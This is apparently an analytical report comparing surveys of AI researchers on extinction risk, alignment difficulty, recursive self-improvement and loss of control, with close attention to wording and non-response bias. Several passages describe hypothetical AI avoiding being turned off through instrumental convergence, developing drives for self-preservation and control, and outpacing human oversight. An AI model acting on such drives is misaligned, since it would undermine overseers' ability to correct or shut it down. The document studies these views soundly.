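Marks's report that more senior employees are more concerned does not seem to hold among published authors. Of those with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, which is close to the figure for all respondents. Of those with at least 20 years in their field, 48% did. Citations and years of experience don't measure rank inside a lab, so Marks could still be right about Anthropic.

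Answers differed more by where people had studied. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% among respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those who had taken it in North America or Europe. The median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the issue and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This could mean that studying the arguments makes people more worried, or that people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

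An appendix table in the journal article shows a far larger gap on the general question, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table lists a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. At least one of the tables must contain an error, so it is better not to rely on the 71% figure.

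### How hard and how important is alignment?

The survey introduced alignment with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His concern is that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system may achieve the goal it was given in a way that harms other things its designers cared about but forgot to mention.

In 2023, 41% of respondents called alignment a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. Respondents in 2016 rated it as less important and less difficult.

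But the respondents did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Timing may be part of the reason. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and a researcher who expects the danger in a quarter of a century can reasonably think the work can wait. If timing did influence their answer, it is one of the answers most likely to have changed since the survey.

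These answers don't directly test claim 3, that nobody has an adequate method for aligning superintelligence. Someone who calls a problem much harder than other problems in the field presumably doesn't think it is solved, but AI Impacts never asked whether a workable method exists. Its closest question was whether users will be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028, which about 61% of respondents thought unlikely or very unlikely. This is relevant to alignment because it is hard to check what a system is pursuing if its explanations are unreliable.

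Respondents were more divided about recursive self-improvement, which worried Coxon most. The 2023 survey presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents gave a median probability of only 10% that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% that it would within 30 years.

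Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people had not set its goals correctly ranked seventh by extreme concern. 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so a low ranking doesn't show that respondents thought a scenario was harmless.

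When AI Impacts asked researchers how far concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This is compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can think that the public worries about the wrong things and still see a real danger. But it suggests that many researchers don't share the wider alarm about AI, so anyone who cites the survey in support of the warnings should mention it.

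### Priority for safety research

The survey's respondents came closest to agreement on claim 4, that safety research should get more priority. In 2023, 70% of the 1,329 people asked thought society should prioritise it more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

Time's short profile *Katja Grace* overstates this by reporting that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, when three in ten did not ask for more of it. The survey also defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and work on long-term existential risks. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw an extra example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no significant difference to the answers. A researcher who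 finds talk of extinction absurd could sincerely answer "much more" because she wants medical AI to be reliable. The 70% is good evidence of support for safety research in this broad sense, but it does not show how many would put extinction first.

### Slowing down, and newer surveys

There was no such majority for claim 5. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Slightly more chose faster progress (23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster, 39% in total) than slower progress (30% somewhat slower and 5% much slower, 35% in total), while 27% chose the current speed. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so the common objection that careful companies would fall behind careless ones did not apply. Support for one company slowing down alone would presumably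 have been lower.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that survey question was different from the one AI Impacts asked.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent evidence in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later her FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". Even the 2024 answers would now be about two years old. Anyone who quotes the AI Impacts figures as current opinion is relying on answers from October 2023, before any of the events that led Coxon and his colleagues to speak up.

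## Why do surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other?

At least half of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in October 2023 gave AI a 5% chance or more of causing human extinction or something about as bad. About nine months later, a team at University College London asked an even larger group what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible because the teams asked different questions. The same researcher could easily have given extinction a 5% chance and named another risk as their biggest worry. Differences in wording also explain some of the other disagreements between surveys, and nonresponse may explain more.

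### A 5% risk and a 3% worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew their sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They listed 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed a random 99,516 of them, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The arXiv pool is broader than that of AI Impacts, which invited only people who had published at six leading venues. The arXiv pool includes scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

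The 3% comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. The table shows the four most common worries, followed by four related to losing control of AI.

| Category | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
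| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The most common worry accounts for only about one answer in ten, so 3.4% is not as small as it looks in a headline. The team also coded "alignment and control" separately from existential risk. One answer in that category was about people using AI to make high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with their interests. The respondent may well have had a catastrophe in mind, but the 3.4% doesn't include them.

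The last four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though the true share may be lower because an answer in two of the categories counts twice. A fair comparison would also merge the categories about people using AI badly, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Loss of control is a minority worry either way. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She too thinks that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

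Suppose a computer vision researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next hundred years. She is also nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election, because she has seen it happen before. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she writes 5%. If the London team asks what worries her most, she writes "misinformation". If every researcher answered as she does, the median in the first survey would be 5%, and nobody in the second would name existential risk.

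Her answers are consistent. If she ranked her worries strictly by probability times harm, extinction would probably come first, but people also worry more about things that are close, familiar or already happening. Conversely, someone who names extinction as his greatest worry might give it a probability of 1% and think that is far too high.

The spread of false information was also the top concern among the AI Impacts respondents, so the two teams got similar answers when they asked about similar things. Both also found that researchers were generally optimistic. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

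The London result is good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most people who publish on AI. This affects how to read Coxon's statement about what the people building AI believe. Most of them may accept that it could kill everyone, but if they resemble the London respondents, few would bring it up first. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was about the same in industry as in universities, although "industry" means any company, not just the frontier labs.

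O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The open question can't show that, because a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of what they think AI may become. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% did, against 1% of those who did not think it inevitable.

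### Surveys that asked about something else

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize three other recent surveys that people could take as evidence for or against the warnings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the question covers only one route to AGI. A respondent could think that current approaches will fail and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years, or agree with the London survey's statement that AGI is inevitable.

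The AAAI survey also found that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The majority view is about what researchers should aim for. It fits well with claim 4, that safety research should get more priority, but a person could hold it without wanting anyone to slow down.

Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the risks and benefits they saw in AI, then used latent profile analysis to group those whose answers followed a similar pattern. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical, while most of the rest had no clear pattern of opinion. In a comparable survey of the public, only 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits and 4.4% were positive. The scientists in the largest group sound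 a lot like the optimists in the AI Impacts survey who still gave disaster at least a 5% chance.

The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, and who should be responsible for governing it. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Support for regulation does not necessarily mean agreement with the warnings, because someone might want stricter rules over privacy or discrimination without thinking about extinction.

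| Survey | Respondents | What respondents had to judge | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or something similar | Median of 5% on three questions and 10% on one |
| London | 4,260 | Their greatest worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AAAI | 475 | Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
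| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 | AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| Pew | 1,013 | AI's effects on society, and its governance | More optimism than among the public, but support for more regulation |

All five results could be true of the same field. A typical researcher in that field would think that AI will probably do more good than harm, that today's methods won't lead to AGI, that governments should regulate more, that misinformation is the most pressing problem, and that there is a small but real chance of disaster.

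Two older surveys asked questions closer to the one about extinction, and their results are harder to reconcile with those of AI Impacts. One, mentioned by Grace and colleagues, was a 2022 survey of researchers who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Of its 327 participants, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The wording could explain the gap, because the 2022 survey asked only about this century and left participants to decide how likely something must be to count as plausible.

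The other survey, from 2019, asked for probabilities of the same five outcomes that AI Impacts uses, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Its 524 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from which AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, whereas AI Impacts got 5% in every round. The populations and answer options were nearly the same, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps the rest of the questionnaire or who chose to reply. Anyone quoting the 5% figure should probably allow that an equally respectable team might have got 2%.

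### How far wording can move an answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions and found the largest framing effect in answers about when machines will be able to do everything people do.

The forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 came from a question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. In both versions, respondents were told to consider only what would be feasible, and to ignore jobs like jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

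The two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. This is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people also had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task".

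AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked in how many years a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probability that the milestone would be feasible within, for example, 10 or 20 years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. But someone might say that there is an even chance within 15 years, and on another day give only a 30% chance within 20 years, even though the chance can't be lower over a longer period.

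The group given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away. The group given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covered the first round of the survey, had already reported framing effects in every prediction question and noted that there was no clear guidance on which wording gives more accurate predictions.

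Analysts make further choices after collecting the answers. Each person gives only three points, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so a date like 2047 is less exact than it looks.

The risk estimates were more consistent, with similar medians on all four questions about catastrophe. But respondents answered all four with a percentage, and an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the answer format may affect estimates much more than the differences between those questions do.

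*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The institute that ran it, which studies how to make better predictions, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, some of them very low, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

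The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which change mattered. Percentages may push people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of rare events may push them towards tiny fractions. Neither result clearly shows what the graduates believed, and many of them probably had no number in mind until somebody asked.

Katja Grace doubts that the effect is a serious problem for the AI Impacts results. She argues in the organization's FAQ that a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also doubts that 5% meant almost no chance when many other respondents entered 10% or 50%. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other examples of rare events, gave somewhat higher figures than the rest.

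Her first argument works well against the idea that researchers have tiny probabilities in mind and round them up, but less well if, like some of the graduates, they have no settled estimate and produce one to suit the format. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public, so the effect would presumably be smaller for them. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would cut an estimate by a factor of 600. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next respondents the "1 in X" version.

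Until someone does, the experiment is a good reason to be cautious about claim 2, that the probability of extinction is at least some stated figure. It casts less doubt on claim 1, that extinction is possible, because people who write "1 in 30 million" still accept that it could happen, though in a much weaker sense than the people giving the warnings intend.

### Are the extinction questions loaded?

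Some researchers object to the AI Impacts questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading them. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an early 2024 article in Scientific American, quotes him as saying that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts this assumption, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer based on it could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

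Grace replies in the FAQ that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example. She accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but she thinks that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that those of a large, fairly well-informed group are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She adds that even rough guesses are enough to refute the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

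The survey offers a partial test of Dietterich's point about the assumption, because only the general question included it. If the assumption had inflated people's answers, the three extinction questions should have produced lower ones, but more people gave at least 10% on those than on the general question. The comparison is imperfect because the questions also describe the outcome differently, but it gives no sign that the assumption created the concern.

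Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The questions also left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. He considers such vagueness dangerous because it distracts from more urgent, existing problems.

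Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She said people should ask researchers about other things too, but that there should be "at least one survey" on this question. She saw the two kinds of concern as compatible, since both are reasons to be careful.

Van Erven is partly right to complain that the question leaves the mechanism open. Leaving it open makes sense if the aim is to estimate the total risk, because a question about, say, engineered viruses would miss every other way AI could end humanity. But it makes agreement harder to interpret. Two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of completely different events, and each might find the other's scenario absurd, which in Miller's terms is poor social calibration.

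O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to asking researchers for predictions. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for a probability also reveals very little about how much researchers disagree or how uncertain they are.

Grace's FAQ predates this paper but responds in part to earlier results from the same survey. She argues that the London methods were worse in most ways that matter, because the team got a lower response rate, did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, did not choose its population transparently, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. The 2026 paper addresses some of these criticisms. It explains how the team found its 165,226 names and states that the team analysed only completed surveys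 from people who had ticked a consent box, but it does not say how many of the missing 20% had left the box unticked.

This reply addresses the quality of the two samples, not whether researchers should be making predictions at all. Grace concedes quite a lot on that second question by listing inconsistent and unreliable predictions as the first limitation of her own survey. But the charge that the survey hides disagreement seems unfair. A median alone does hide it, but Grace and her colleagues also published the spread of answers and stressed how wide it was. An open question like the London one avoids prompting people to think of extinction, but it can't measure how likely they think extinction is.

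Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that she has little reason to please anyone, because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published all of its questions, so readers can check the wording. The more serious problem is that readers have no direct way to know what the people who didn't answer would have said.

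### The people who didn't reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. If r is the share of invited people who reply, the share p of all invited people who hold some view is

p = r × p(respondents) + (1 − r) × p(non-respondents)

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey reply, and half of those hold the view. They make up 7.5% of everyone invited. Without further evidence, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the other 85% all reject the view, to 92.5%, if they all hold it. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow that range if still only 15% replied.

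The teams measure their response rates differently, which makes the two surveys look more alike than they are. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of the people they invited completed it. Grace puts the London rate at 4%, which matches the number of surveys the team analysed. The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that did not work. The table gives both surveys' response rates as shares of all invitations sent.

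| Share of invitations | AI Impacts (20,066 sent) | London (99,516 sent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened or started the survey | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| Gave answers that the team analysed | 13.8% | 4.3% |

AI Impacts' response rate was at least twice the London team's by every measure, probably in part because it paid participants and the London team did not. When AI Impacts tested this on small pilot groups, the response was substantially higher in the group it offered money. Rates this low are fairly normal for large surveys, and Bao and colleagues got 8%.

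The full range from 7.5% to 92.5% is too pessimistic, because it allows for non-respondents who all think alike. A more useful test is how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a particular finding. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That group would be a minority of everyone invited if its share among non-respondents were below about 49%, only nine percentage points lower than among respondents. The claim that most AI researchers see a risk of at least 5% is therefore fragile. The group would be less than a quarter of everyone invited only if its share among non-respondents were below about 19%, a third of the share among respondents, so the claim that a large minority of researchers see such a risk is much safer.

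The London finding is quite robust by the same test, despite the lower response rate. About 3.7% of the people invited answered the open question. For existential risk to be the greatest worry of even a fifth of everyone invited, it would have to be six times as common among people who didn't answer as among those who did.

Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias by comparing public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

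These gaps matter only if the missing groups hold different views. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Women thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely, but they made up only about one in ten of those invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the survey. She was right, but the highly cited researchers who did respond were about as worried as other respondents. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't correct for that omission, because neither group includes people who publish only at those conferences.

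A more basic limit is that a comparison of this kind can show that the survey has too few women or too few senior researchers, but not whether, among senior men in industry, those frightened of AI were more likely to reply.

Grace gives several further arguments that respondents weren't disproportionately people worried about AI risk, or not by much. The invitation did not mention risk. Of the people who opened the survey, 15% left without answering anything, and they could have seen only the first three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Probably the best argument is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend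 a quarter of an hour on a survey to warn people about it.

Some people do skip surveys because of their opinions, as Dietterich did, and Grace knows of a few others. In the 2024 round she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why, and two of the twelve who used it objected to consequences they expected from such research. She mentions 10% as a possible share of non-respondents who skipped the survey because of their opinions, but doubts it is that high. Even if it were, and all of them gave disaster less than a 5% chance while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of everyone invited who gave it at least 5% would fall only from 58% to 53%. But twelve people are far too few to settle the matter, and opinions may also influence people who say they don't have time, since someone more worried might have found the time.

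O'Donovan and colleagues assume that their survey has some self-selection bias too, but they don't estimate it, and its direction is hard to guess. They were mainly interested in researchers' views on responsibility, so people who care about the social effects of AI may have been keener to reply. Those people might be more likely than others to name misinformation or job losses, and less likely to name extinction.

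### English-language surveys and missing countries

The London team offered its survey only in English, to people who had published in English. Respondents who gave their country of work listed 92 countries, but 29% worked in the European Union, 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and only 8% in China. China almost certainly has several times as many AI researchers as the United Kingdom, so its researchers are badly underrepresented. The survey is therefore better evidence about researchers in Europe and North America than about those in China.

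AI Impacts' survey had a better geographic spread by one measure. Its question about machines outperforming humans at every task had roughly 1,600 respondents whose places of study could be compared, and 39% of them had taken their first degree in Asia, more than in either Europe or North America. But someone with a first degree from Beijing may no longer work in China, and Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea. Grace and colleagues do not report separate results for China. Payment may also have been less of an incentive in some countries, where the payment service could not send rewards and people could only choose a donation to charity.

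Where people studied does seem to matter. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a higher median risk and expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others. Since people in Asia were also less likely to respond, Grace argues that a representative survey would have found somewhat more concern. That is plausible for the authors AI Impacts invited, but it is a weaker guide to researchers who work in China and publish mainly in Chinese, whom neither team tried to reach.

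## Do academics, company researchers and safety specialists disagree?

Safety specialists give much higher probabilities of catastrophe than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median was 25% and mean 34%, compared with a median of 5% on most of the AI Impacts questions. Academics and company researchers seem to be closer together. They differ most clearly over how soon, and how explosively, AI will take over AI research.

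The summit question did not mention AI, so some attendees may have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their figures. They also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

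The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the event, invited prominent people who already worked on existential risk, so the attendees were far from a random sample of safety specialists. Someone who had studied the danger and found it negligible would probably have moved on to other work and not been invited. The published results also cover only those who agreed to share their answers. One critic objected that the guest list favoured people who already shared a particular set of ideas, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

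A broader panel of experts gave lower figures for a different outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A summit attendee who answered 25% could agree with these figures if most of that 25% was for humans losing control without mass deaths.

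Despite their high estimates, the attendees leaned slightly towards the view that people working on existential risk should put fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. By contrast, 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three sub-fields that most needed a significant increase. This doesn't contradict claim 4, that safety research deserves more priority, because the question was about how one community should divide its own effort. But it is a little evidence against the assumption that the most worried people all want more alignment research.

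Earlier surveys of specialists show how much the results depend on who is asked and how. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a survey sent to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020. It got 75 replies, with a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Nine months later, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median probability was 30% that AI would make the future drastically worse by not doing what the people deploying it intended.

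Bensinger's question should have produced the lower figure, because it left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. Its figure was higher, perhaps partly because Clarke and colleagues offered a list of percentages to choose from, 14 of them below 10%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger also had more respondents from his own institute, MIRI. Those who said they worked there gave a mean of 80%, while those from OpenAI gave about 21%.

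Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. In his survey, 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did. He first made the prediction in 2017, and views may have changed by 2021. Still, he knew this small field well and overestimated how many people in it agreed, which is a reason for caution about what Coxon and Wang report about their colleagues.

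### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Of those emailed, 111 took part.

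Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to follow one of two patterns. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control once it was advanced enough. The table gives average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

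| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

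Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but safety researchers differed from both. "Industry" again means any company, so we can't learn much about the frontier labs from that column. The safety column is also less reliable than it looks. Every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, so it probably covers just seven people, most of whom had been on the same fellowship.

The statement in the last row had the most support, with 78% of all respondents agreeing (77% in the paper's own table). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The 78% is therefore good evidence that concern is respectable, but it does little to support any particular probability of extinction.

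Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals whatever their final goals are. For example, a system built to prove theorems would have a reason to avoid being turned off, because it couldn't prove theorems while off. The idea is central to the argument for worrying about AI even if nobody designs it to be hostile.

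The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the correlation was only −0.23 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was clearer for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

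The seven safety researchers might account for nearly all of the −0.23 correlation. If they all knew the term well, and familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else, the correlation for the whole sample would still be about −0.2, given roughly the averages and spread in Field's results. The correlation among academics alone would be a much better guide to whether knowing the idea matters.

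Many researchers also evidently accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Such terms come largely from the community that has worried about AI for longest, so knowing them is an imperfect measure of knowing the arguments and partly reflects time spent around that community.

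### Academics and companies on self-improving AI

To compare academics with researchers at frontier companies, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) held long interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The others worked at non-profits or elsewhere in industry.

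Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse by speeding up progress. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it.

The 80% figure can't be extended to AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, found partly by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion" and partly through personal contacts and recommendations. Those who accepted had probably thought about the subject far more than most of their colleagues. One of them, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

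The two groups differed most over an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, faster and faster, until it can continue without human help. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, through steady improvement of current methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, because even experts cannot tell in advance which ideas will do so.

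The groups differed only in degree. Sixteen interviews contained some technical doubt about explosive growth, but only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. One researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change that outsiders could observe as it happened. The groups had only seven and nine people, so the results could have been different if a few other people had agreed to take part.

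Interviewees also described very different cultures at companies and universities. Company leaders encourage staff to discuss self-improving AI. One student said that someone who raises it at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of competence, so a person who doesn't criticise an idea seems not to know enough about it.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) gives a historical reason for this caution. AI went through "winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Academics responded by concentrating on rigorous results and avoiding predictions. At a 2017 meeting, Conitzer, himself an academic, could easily tell the wary academics from the futurists, one of whom began a conversation by asking when he thought the intelligence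 explosion would happen.

By November 2026 he found people harder to sort. Academics were still a bit more cautious, but hardly any AI researcher would confidently name a concrete task that AI won't manage soon. If he is right, the gap that Field and colleagues found in 2025 may already have narrowed. His account also suggests that academics avoid speculating partly because they consider it unprofessional, so an academic who declines to discuss extinction doesn't necessarily think it unlikely.

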